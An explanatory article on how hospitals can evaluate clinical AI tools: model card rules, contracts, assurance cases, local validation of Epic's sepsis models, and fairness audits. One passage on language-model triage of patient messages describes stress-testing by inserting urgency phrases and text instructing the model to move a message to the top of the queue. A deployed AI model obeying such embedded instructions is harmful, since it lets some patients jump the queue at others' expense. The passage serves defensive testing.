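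Most commenters opposed this part of the proposal. According to Nonalgorithmic, some of them pointed out that a model card's real readers are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who use it before a tool reaches any ward. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels and argued that the cards help reveal whether a tool could produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by showing which patients the training data reflect.

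ONC accepted that transparency has value but removed the requirement. It repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the burden discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give providers more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention model cards.

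Leaving algorithms to the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule is the least convincing part of ONC's case. Many of these tools are exempt from FDA review, and HHS had expected the disclosures, which ONC has now abolished, to help hospitals comply with the nondiscrimination rule.

The $1.55 billion savings estimate covers all of HTI-5, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

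HTI-1 had serious limits too. It covered deterioration alerts and readmission scores that came with certified record software, but not a state's formula for home care, an insurer's model or a national transplant score. It gave the information to users, not patients, and a developer could comply even if the results it disclosed were poor. Even so, hospitals will miss it. Olsen (2026) reported in June, in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, that when HHS asked the health sector about AI policy, the sector wanted, among other things, help with evaluating tools.

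A hospital that uses certified software should save a copy of every model card before 28 December, while developers still have to provide them. It can later use the cards to compare the supplier's promises with what the tool does.

### Putting the duties into a contract

Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. The supplier should also warrant that its answers are true, which gives the hospital a remedy if they are false. The contract should include five other terms.

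- Test access. Before signing and for as long as it uses the tool, the hospital can run invented patients and past records through it without paying extra. It can also appoint someone else to do the testing.

- Notice of changes. The supplier gives, say, 60 days' written notice before it changes the model, the inputs or a recommended cut-off. It runs the old and new versions on the same patients and reports who changes places. An update can leave the AUC exactly where it was and still replace ten of the thirty patients who would have received a home visit. The hospital can keep the old version until it has checked the new one.

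- Results by patient group. The supplier reports the results for each main group at the cut-off the hospital will use, and gives the number of patients behind each figure. If a group is too small for a reliable result, the supplier states this and does not quietly leave the group out.

- The right to publish. The hospital can publish what it finds, including bad results. The supplier gets 30 days to point out factual errors but has no veto. Without this term, the next hospital may have to discover the same fault on its own patients.

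- Exit. The hospital can leave without penalty if the tool fails an agreed test, a regulator withdraws it, or the supplier withholds information it promised. The hospital keeps the scores, inputs and version numbers, because patients may appeal long after the tool has gone. It also keeps a written method for allocating care without the tool, since otherwise it cannot really afford to leave.

A small hospital may not get these terms, especially from the company that already runs its health records. Hospitals can gain bargaining power by buying together or agreeing on standard terms. Governments have the most bargaining power, because suppliers want to keep a state that buys an assessment tool for thousands of people. Arkansas could have demanded test access before it cut anyone's care hours.

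Contracts are still a poor substitute for a general rule. HTI-1 gave a rural clinic the same information as a famous teaching hospital, whereas under a contract each buyer gets only what it can negotiate. Patients also usually can't enforce the contract.

### Trade secrets and confidential review

Suppliers object that disclosure would help their competitors. This worry is reasonable for a model's parameters, which a rival could copy in minutes after the supplier had spent years producing them. It is much less reasonable for most of the items in the table above, since nobody can rebuild a model from a list of its failures or the name of its funder.

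When the secret does matter, an outsider can examine the model in confidence:

1. The hospital and the supplier agree on the questions and choose a reviewer with no stake in the answer.
2. The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the supplier's computers, or in a secure system that prevents anyone from copying the model or the patients' records.
3. The supplier reads the draft report. It may remove technical details that would help a competitor, but it may not remove or soften findings.
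4. The hospital receives a report of what the reviewer tested, what she found and what she was not allowed to see.
5. A neutral party stores a copy of the version she examined, so that a court or an investigator can return to it after a dispute.

When Idaho called its home care formula a trade secret, a confidential reviewer could have found the flawed data behind it without a lawsuit.

But a confidential report would have given the people who lost care little basis for challenging that loss. It is reasonable to keep the model's mechanism confidential. Patients should still be able to see their own data and the rule that turns scores into care, because they need both to dispute a decision.

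### What each level of access can reveal

An assessor with access only to outputs can submit patient data and see the resulting scores. This is enough to find some serious faults, such as the error that kept livers from British cancer patients. Assessors can also learn which inputs change the score and by how much, at least for the cases they submit.

Rare faults can easily escape this kind of test. If a fault affects a share q of patients, the chance that n randomly chosen test patients all miss it is:

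P(no test patient is affected) = (1 − q)ⁿ

A test on 300 patients has a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 1,000. With 3,000 patients, the chance falls to about 5%. Choosing unusual patients on purpose works better, but the assessor has to guess which ones to choose. She also has to notice that an affected score is wrong, and she can't tell from scores alone whether the predictions came true.

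The next level of access adds patients' records and later outcomes, a description of the training data, and the supplier's own test reports. Obermeyer and colleagues had this sort of access to the American software that chose patients for extra care, and they found that cost was the wrong target without needing the model's parameters. An assessor at this level can check calibration, look for groups that the training data left out, and find out whether the supplier tested the model on the same patients used to train it. She may not be able to discover why the model makes a particular mistake.

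Full access adds the model's code and parameters, and the means to retrain it. In Arkansas, someone had to examine the program itself to find that it mishandled cerebral palsy. An assessor with full access can search for such a fault directly and retrain the model without a suspicious variable to see what changes. But if the model is very large, she may still not understand how it reaches its scores.

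Full access to the model is not much use without patient data. Someone who read every line of the cost-based software but had no medical records would have found that it worked as its makers intended. For most purchases, a hospital should therefore insist on outputs, data and documents. It should also ask for full access when a wrong ranking could lead to deaths, or when tests find a pattern that nobody can explain.

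### Choosing an outside assessor

Few hospitals have the staff to do all this themselves. They can use four kinds of outside checks, which establish quite different things.

| | Independence | Access | Who pays | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator review | Independent of supplier and hospital | Mostly documents and test results that the supplier submits | The supplier | The product meets legal requirements for its stated use |
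| Third-party audit | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Whatever the contract allows, up to the full model | The hospital or the supplier; expensive for one hospital alone | Answers to agreed questions about one version |
| Accreditation | Independent of the hospital, which pays a fee | Policies, records and interviews, but rarely the model | The hospital, in fees and staff time | The organisation follows certain procedures |
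| Assurance laboratory | Depends on who owns and funds the laboratory | Usually the model's outputs on the laboratory's own patient data | The supplier, or several buyers together | Measured performance on those patients |

Accreditation is easy to misread because a hospital can have an AI committee, good training and a complete register of its tools, and still use a score that ranks its patients badly.

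The main American effort of this kind comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. In September 2025 they issued joint guidance for health care organisations on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continued quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. They planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Because this guidance is about procedures, a buyer should ask whether any certificate covers the hospital's procedures or the product. The coalition has also published a model card template, which a hospital could attach to a contract now that HTI-5 is removing the federal version.

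An assurance laboratory tests models from many suppliers on patient data that the suppliers have never seen. In 2023 people connected with the coalition proposed a national network of such laboratories. One good test could serve hundreds of hospitals, and suppliers could not tune their models to the data. But the organisations with enough data and expertise to run a laboratory are often large hospitals and technology companies that develop AI themselves, a conflict of interest that some members of Congress raised in 2024. The patients in a laboratory's data may also differ from the buyer's.

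Third-party assessors have lacked an agreed method. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that borrows from business accounting. The paper distinguishes an audit, which usually examines a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how people built and run the system and can begin much earlier. Assessors use four documents: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group of people involved, a grid for grading the system against good practice, and a template for the final report.

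Kim and colleagues tried the method on a large private company's tool for labelling business documents and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. The study found early evidence that the method was comprehensive, could be used in two very different organisations, and picked up problems specific to each system. The researchers also learned that assessors need some freedom to adapt the method, and that it matters when in a system's life the assessment takes place.

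The housing test is encouraging because housing assistance, like clinical care, is scarce, and an agency has to decide who goes without. But neither tool was clinical, and the people who designed the method also applied it. In a stronger test, several independent teams would examine the same system, some with the method and some without, and researchers would compare the faults they found. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

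They want assurance to be constructive, with the assessor helping the developers improve the system. This is sensible early on but becomes awkward if the same assessor later has to judge whether the system is good enough, because she is then partly judging her own advice. A hospital could use one assessor to help fix a tool and another to decide whether it is ready.

### Building an assurance case

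By this stage the hospital may have a model card, a regulator's certificate, an auditor's report and test results. These documents alone don't establish that the tool is acceptable, so an assurance case connects them by setting out what the hospital claims about the tool, why the evidence supports each claim, and what remains doubtful. The NHS in England requires one kind of assurance case, called a safety case, for health software.

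Suppose the emergency department in a retirement town wants to buy a triage score that sorts patients into five levels of urgency. One part of its case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this department, the score will put at least 95% of patients who need life-saving treatment within an hour into the two most urgent levels. |
| Argument | The score did this at other hospitals, this hospital will run the same version, and its patients are similar enough to theirs. |
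| Evidence | At six other hospitals the score caught 485 of 500 such patients, or 97%. An outside auditor confirmed the version number. The hospital compared its patients' ages and complaints with those in the tests. |
| Unresolved doubt | Only 21 of the 500 patients were over 85. The score caught all 21, but this hospital sees many more patients of that age. |

Catching 21 out of 21 patients in the tests doesn't rule out a failure rate well above the 5% that the claim allows. A score that missed 13% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 21, since 0.87²¹ is about 0.05. Someone who read only the 97% figure would not have noticed this. The argument also depends on the patients being similar.

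The hospital could still use the score but limit the claim to patients aged 85 or under, and have nurses triage older patients without the score until it has local results. Whatever the hospital decides, the case should name who must resolve the doubt and by when. Since the manager who wants to buy the tool can usually write a persuasive argument for it, somebody else should try to refute the case before the hospital accepts it.

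The more the software may do without a human decision, the stronger the case for it has to be. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes an "autonomy safety case", which ties a system's authority to evidence from the place where it runs and to the risks that remain. Its scale has five levels, from giving information to managing care autonomously. A triage score that waits for a nurse to confirm each change to the queue would probably sit in the middle, and one that reorders the queue at once would sit a level higher, so evidence that is enough for the first might not be enough for the second.

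Liu and Liu present this as a proposal and say that others still need to test whether it is workable and how it affects care. Hospitals can already use one of their suggestions, to reduce or suspend a system's authority when the conditions behind its case no longer hold. If the supplier of the triage score releases a new version, the hospital can no longer argue that it is running the software that was tested. It should then have nurses confirm every change to the queue until someone has repeated the tests.

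## Testing accuracy on local patients before use

The case for the retirement town's triage score assumed that the town's patients were similar enough to patients at six other hospitals. Local validation removes the need for that assumption, because the hospital runs the model on its own patients and counts how often the model is right. This takes analysts' time, but the hospital usually has the records already.

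### Setting up the test

Suppose a hospital wants a score to choose which ward patients get a monitored bed, where staff can watch heart rate and breathing continuously. It could test the score in six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the time of prediction. "Who gets a monitored bed at the 8 a.m. meeting" is specific enough to test, and "deterioration risk" isn't. The hospital also chooses the outcome, such as death or an emergency transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and writes down what result would persuade it to buy.
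2. Assemble past patients. The sample should cover everyone on the wards at 8 a.m. over a recent period, including people with missing tests, and nobody whose records the supplier used for training.
3. Exclude information that arrived after clinicians already suspected the problem. If a nurse called the intensive care team at 6 a.m., a high score at 8 would have told her nothing.
4. Score the patients with the exact version on offer, using only what the record held at 8 a.m. A blood sample from 7 a.m. may not have produced a result until 10.
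5. Compare the score with current practice, on the same patients and with the same number of beds.
6. Start silent running, which means that the model scores live patients while the hospital hides its output from the staff who treat them.

Silent running, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output, exposes faults that tests on past records miss. For example, a nurse may take a pulse at 6 a.m. and enter it at 9, but the old record may show only the earlier time. A test on that record would then use the pulse for a 7 a.m. prediction, when the live model would not yet have it. Silent running also shows how many alerts staff would receive on a busy day and whether the software crashes. It should continue until enough patients have had the outcome being predicted, which can take many months if the outcome is rare.

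The hospital should test the score's accuracy on its own patients before anyone starts using it. Once staff see the alerts, they order tests and treatments in response, and it becomes hard to tell what would have happened without the alerts.

### A worked example with 40 beds

In a hypothetical test, 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. The new score's alert flags 120 patients, including 30 of those 50. But the hospital has only 40 monitored beds, so the analysts also look at the 40 patients with the highest scores, and do the same for the hospital's current score.

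| How the hospital selects patients | Selected | True cases found | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score, everyone above the alert cut-off | 120 | 30 | 60% | 25% |
| New score, 40 highest | 40 | 16 | 32% | 40% |
| Current score, 40 highest | 40 | 14 | 28% | 35% |
| A perfect score | 40 | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| Drawing lots | 40 | 2 on average | 4% | 5% |

A sales presentation would probably lead with the 60%, which is a fair figure for a hospital that can act on 120 alerts. At a positive predictive value of 25%, staff review four patients for each true case. If each review takes ten minutes, they spend 20 hours finding 30 patients. That might be worthwhile if an alert only prompts a nurse to take another look.

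When the score is used to fill beds, though, its sensitivity is 32%. It is lower because the hospital has fewer than 120 beds, not because the model has changed. A buyer should therefore ask for results at the number of places it has, since figures for any other number don't apply to its hospital.

The most relevant comparison for the purchase is between the 16 patients the new score finds and the 14 the current one finds. Two more patients per thousand would get a monitored bed before they deteriorated, which could be worth paying for, but the difference may be due to chance. Suppose the new score finds six patients that the current one misses, and the current one finds four that the new one misses. If the two scores were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 75% of the time. Even if the new score finds all 14 of the current score's patients and two more, the chance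 is 50%. The hospital needs a bigger test. With 10,000 patients and a split of 60 to 40, the chance would fall to about 6%.

The small number of cases makes the other results uncertain too. With 30 of 50 cases found, the true sensitivity at the alert cut-off could easily be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

The test is also biased against the current score, which has been deciding who gets a monitored bed. When a patient stays well because of the bed, the test counts the current score's prediction as a false alarm. The new score's lead of two could therefore be due to this bias, even in a huge sample.

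The model predicted 80 cases (8% of patients), but only 50 occurred (5%). This overestimate may do no harm if the hospital selects the 40 patients with the highest scores, but too many will qualify if it uses a fixed threshold such as 20%. A doctor who tells a family the predicted risk will also mislead them. The supplier can often correct this by lowering every patient's predicted odds in the same proportion, which doesn't change their ranking. But comparing the averages doesn't show whether the model is wrong by the same amount for everyone, so the analysts should compare predicted and observed risk at several risk levels, especially near the cut-off.

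None of these figures is an AUC, and the AUC alone would not be enough to decide whether to buy the model. Pairing each of the 50 patients who deteriorate with each of the 950 who don't gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the model ranks the patient who deteriorates higher. Suppose eight of the 16 true cases in the top 40 each fall below 100 patients who stay well. The model now ranks 800 more pairs wrongly. Suppose also that eight true cases near the bottom of the list each rise above 100 such patients, but still rank too low to get a bed. That corrects 800 other pairs, so the AUC is unchanged, yet the top 40 could now include as few as eight true cases.

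The AUC doesn't depend on the number of beds, the time a review takes or the performance of the existing score. It is useful for ruling out a very poor model before anyone does the rest of the evaluation.

The example assumes that all patients arrive before the hospital gives out the first bed, which makes any score look better than it would in practice. The analysts should instead replay the period day by day and, each time a bed becomes free, give it to the highest-ranked patient then on the wards. This usually takes more programming than calculating an AUC, but it answers the hospital's question.

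On these results, the hospital shouldn't buy the score to fill monitored beds. It could extend the test or consider using the score to prompt nurse reviews. Before using it for nurse reviews, the hospital would have to find out how many cases the current score catches among its own top 120, which nobody in the example has checked.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model for years before outsiders published this kind of test. Epic Systems, whose record software accounted for 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a weighted formula that scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported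 an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the hospital's alert cut-off. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis.

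The Michigan researchers also found that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 to find one such patient. That ratio is a better guide to the model's value than its sensitivity, because a warning is most useful when the doctor hasn't already acted.

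Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, another case of the wrong target. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

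Epic disputed the study. It said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low cut-off that suits a rapid response team with time to check many patients. A higher cut-off would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. It denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula.

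Some of this is reasonable, since cut-offs do depend on who responds to the alert, and 183 patients is a lot of people. But the hospital's own operations committee had chosen the cut-off of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher cut-off would have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and changing the cut-off doesn't change the AUC. As for secrecy, reading the formula doesn't show how well it works.

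### When the model follows the doctor

A sepsis model can look accurate because it detects that doctors are already treating sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affected the results of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

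| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that a doctor suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (lactate in the blood can rise in sepsis). In 85% of stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the score and trigger an alert for the condition she already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage.

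An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, but it may exaggerate the problem a little, because any model has fewer test results to work with early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Leakage therefore probably explains only part of the drop in Epic's model. Whatever the cause, a model that can't identify patients before their doctors do has little use as an early warning.

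A hospital can repeat this analysis for other conditions if it has a list of the orders that show a clinician already suspects the condition, and the time of each order. If the AUC falls steeply when the analysts exclude scores produced after those orders, the supplier's headline figure partly reflected the clinicians' own suspicions.

### Evaluations of the revised model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

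Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients at four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its results barely fell when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier evaluation of 35,076 emergency department visits found an AUC of 0.90.

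| Evaluation | Hospital stays and visits | Model | AUC per stay | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 in four health systems | Tuned to each site, in use | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26%, at 60% sensitivity |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 in nine hospitals | Trained locally, silent | 0.89 | 11%, at 82% sensitivity |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 in three hospitals | Standard version, silent | 0.86 | 14.5%, at 62% sensitivity |

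The second row comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, did nearly what a careful buyer should do. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, then ran it silently for almost six months in 2024, storing a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing any scores to clinicians.

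These AUCs are respectable, but most alerts are still false, and the studies give hospitals several reasons to be cautious about relying on results from elsewhere.

The right cut-off varies widely between hospitals. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases, and nothing on the screen would have revealed the problem. The model also did worse at the two sites that were purely referral centres, where patients tend to be more complicated and sepsis often begins later in the stay. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

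Some patients get no usable score in time. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour as unreliable if a blood count isn't back. The sensitivity published by Wong and colleagues therefore leaves out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and a hospital with a slow laboratory could easily have a larger share.

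The choice of patients can inflate the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of those patients were plainly not septic, so ranking them below the septic patients was easy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital choosing which inpatients should get extra attention.

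The definition of the outcome can also change the measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues tried three standard definitions of sepsis on the same scores and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The definition with the highest AUC didn't have the highest precision, because it also produced the fewest cases. They also repeated the test for leakage. Excluding scores recorded after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference under the definition used to train the model, but excluding all scores after the first lactate order cut the AUC to 0.75.

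Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic problem with counting one score per stay. The usual method takes the highest score shortly before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A nurse can't choose scores this way, because she has to decide whether to act on the current score without knowing who will develop sepsis. When the researchers judged each hour's current score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

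Their figure is lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found over a similar eight-hour period. Local training may explain some of the difference, and the two teams also calculated their figures differently. But whichever figure is closer for a given hospital, the conclusion that alerts need testing one at a time seems right.

Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting, a common setting that silences further alerts for eight hours after the first. The AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silences a later warning that would have mattered. Hospitals will keep using muting because it makes the alerts bearable, so they should test the model with muting on if the wards will use it that way.

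Doctors at the four sites in Wong and colleagues' study could see version 2's alerts, and an alert might have prompted the orders for cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Running the model silently would have avoided this problem, and the researchers would have preferred to test both versions that way, but the sites already depended on the alerts for care. They found that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

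### The Deterioration Index and how many hospitals test

Epic also supplies a Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In 2020 hospitals used it on patients with COVID-19 before independent researchers had validated it for them. The wards were full and the score was already on the screen. But the model was built from records that predated the disease, and its ranking could influence who got scarce attention. A busy hospital could have relied on its existing bedside assessments until it had treated its first few hundred COVID-19 patients, then run a basic check of the index.

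*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools independent tests of several Epic models, including the Deterioration Index and the first sepsis model. The models' AUCs were generally lower than Epic reported and varied a lot between hospitals. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals where it obtained them, but other hospitals can't rely on getting the same results.

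More hospitals now say they test predictive models for accuracy on their own data. In 2023, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those tested them this way, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had done such checks on at least some of their models, and 71% had checked most or all of them, up from 63% a year earlier in the same series.

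These figures deserve some scepticism because hospitals report on themselves, and the survey covers whether they evaluated a model but not how. A hospital that calculated one AUC from old records could answer yes, as could Mass General Brigham after running a model silently for six months. Another 15% of respondents didn't know. Among hospitals belonging to a larger system, 76% had checked most or all of their models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. A small independent hospital may have the most unusual patients and nobody to run the test, so it has good reason to share an analyst with its neighbours.

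### Extra tests for triage tools built on language models

By 2025, generative AI, which produces text, had become more widespread in American hospitals than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Some hospitals are trying it for triage, to allocate scarce staff time. For example, when a patient messages her doctor through the hospital's website, a language model classifies the message as needing an answer now or able to wait.

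Mass General Brigham tested six AI models on 1,303 such messages, of which 134 were urgent. According to Bruce (2026), in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed none of the urgent ones, and a model that the hospital ran on its own computers did as well as the cloud services. This is an impressive result on real messages, but with no misses in 134, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. A hospital should also check the false alarms, because a model that marked every message urgent would miss none either.

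A language model needs all the tests that an ordinary score does, and a few more.

Testing starts with repeated runs of the same message because they take little effort. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different urgency level on a second try. Suppose a model recognises a particular urgent message 90% of the time. A single test will probably record a success, but if five patients send messages like it, the chance that the model misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The hospital can submit each test message ten times and count how many messages are rated urgent in some runs and routine in others. Suppliers can often reduce the randomness with a setting, but the model may still give the same wrong answer every time.

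A clinician can test whether the model responds to the illness or to the wording by rewriting a real message about chest pain. She writes several versions with the same facts: one terse, one rambling, one full of spelling mistakes, and one that mentions the pain only in the last line, after a question about a bill. The model should give them all the same urgency. She then changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the pain began an hour ago or went away last year, and the urgency should change. Ordinary scores don't need this test because they take the pulse as a number, however the patient describes it.

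Patients who want a quick reply also have a reason to learn which wording moves a message up the queue. The testers should add phrases such as "please treat this as urgent" to routine messages, along with text that instructs the model to put the message at the top. If these additions raise a message's priority, patients who know about them will get answers sooner and everyone else will wait longer.

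The test messages should be recent, local and unpublished. A language model may have seen published practice cases and their answers during training, so a high score on those could reflect memory. The hospital should also record the exact model version, its instructions and its settings, and repeat the whole test whenever any of these changes. A supplier can quickly reword the instructions without changing the model, and the model may then miss urgent messages it used to catch.

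## Testing for unfair treatment of patient groups

A score can perform well across a hospital's patients overall but poorly for some groups. An auditor can check for this without seeing inside the model, but she needs each patient's inputs, score and outcome, a record of who got the resource, and a way to identify each patient's group. A hospital that has removed race from a model still needs to know patients' race to test the results for racial differences.

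She should choose the groups before she looks at any results. Sex, age, race, disability and language are candidates, and staff can suggest others, such as people who live far from the hospital. If she runs 20 independent comparisons of groups that the score treats identically, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Keeping the list short reduces this risk, and repeating any surprising result on new patients helps identify false alarms.

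### Dividing the 40 beds between two groups

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorated, and the new score assigned 16 of the 40 monitored beds to patients among those 50. Suppose the 1,000 patients belong to two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 |
| Cases the model predicted | 60 | 20 |
| Patients who deteriorated | 35 | 15 |
| Beds received | 32 | 8 |
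| True cases given a bed | 13 | 3 |
| Share of the group given a bed | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 37% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 38% |

A patient who is about to deteriorate has a 37% chance of getting a bed in group A but only a 20% chance in group B. Both groups deteriorate at the same rate, 5%, so greater need doesn't explain why group A, with 70% of the patients, gets 80% of the beds. An auditor who compared only positive predictive values would probably still pass this score, because the patients given beds are about equally likely to be about to deteriorate in either group.

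One possible reason is that the model overestimates the number of cases by 71% in group A and by 33% in group B, which probably pushes group A's patients up the list. The auditor should also check calibration near the cut-off.

Comparing AUCs across patient groups could easily miss unfair treatment. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.74 for white patients, yet the model underestimated Black patients' risk. A model can rank patients within a group almost correctly by risk and still underestimate the risk of the group as a whole.

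Group B has only 15 cases, so its results are very uncertain. If the score had identified one more of those cases, its sensitivity for the group would have been 27%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%. Even if the score worked equally well for both groups, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time. The hospital therefore can't conclude that the score is unfair, but it shouldn't accept "no significant difference" as proof of fairness either. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the range for group B would narrow to 14–27%.

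Small patient groups also make published audits hard to interpret. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests, but one set of test patients included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of 4.2 million American veterans' records in which results were still hard to interpret for small groups, such as American Indian patients, and for combinations such as women over 65. Pooling data from several years or hospitals helps, provided the model and the care were much the same throughout.

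### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A better score could in principle make every measure in the table equal, because both groups deteriorate at the same rate. When the rates differ, this is generally impossible. For any group, let p be the share who deteriorate, s the sensitivity, v the positive predictive value and b the share who get a bed. There are two ways to work out the share of the group who are true cases with a bed, and they must agree:

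s × p = v × b

Suppose 5% of group A and 10% of group B deteriorate. If sensitivity and positive predictive value are the same in both groups, group B must get beds at twice group A's rate. If the hospital gives both groups beds at the same rate, sensitivity or positive predictive value must differ between them, unless the score finds no true cases.

The conflict remains even if the groups don't have to get equal shares of beds. If sensitivity is 32% and positive predictive value is 40% in both groups, 2.5% of the patients who stay well in group A would get a bed, compared with 5.3% in group B. Those two rates would be equal only if the positive predictive value were 100%.

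The hospital therefore has to decide which measure matters most, based on what happens to patients with high scores. A false alarm that gives a patient a monitored bed does her little harm, though it uses up a bed. If a high score means losing a ventilator, a false alarm could kill her. When a high score brings a scarce benefit, sensitivity and calibration near the cut-off probably deserve the most weight. Sensitivity shows whether sick patients in one group miss out more often, and calibration shows whether the same score means the same risk in each group.

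*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness (2025)* shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data represent the patients well but reflect real-world disparities. An auditor should therefore write down why she thinks the groups differ before she decides what a gap in performance means. For example, one group may reach hospital later.

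### Changing one input at a time

To find the cause of a gap, the auditor can change only one input and rerun the ranking. She might relabel group B's patients as group A. If they now get 12 beds instead of 8, the model's direct use of group membership probably explains the gap. If nothing changes, she can try other inputs that differ between the groups. For example, group B may have more missing blood test results, and the software treats missing results as normal.

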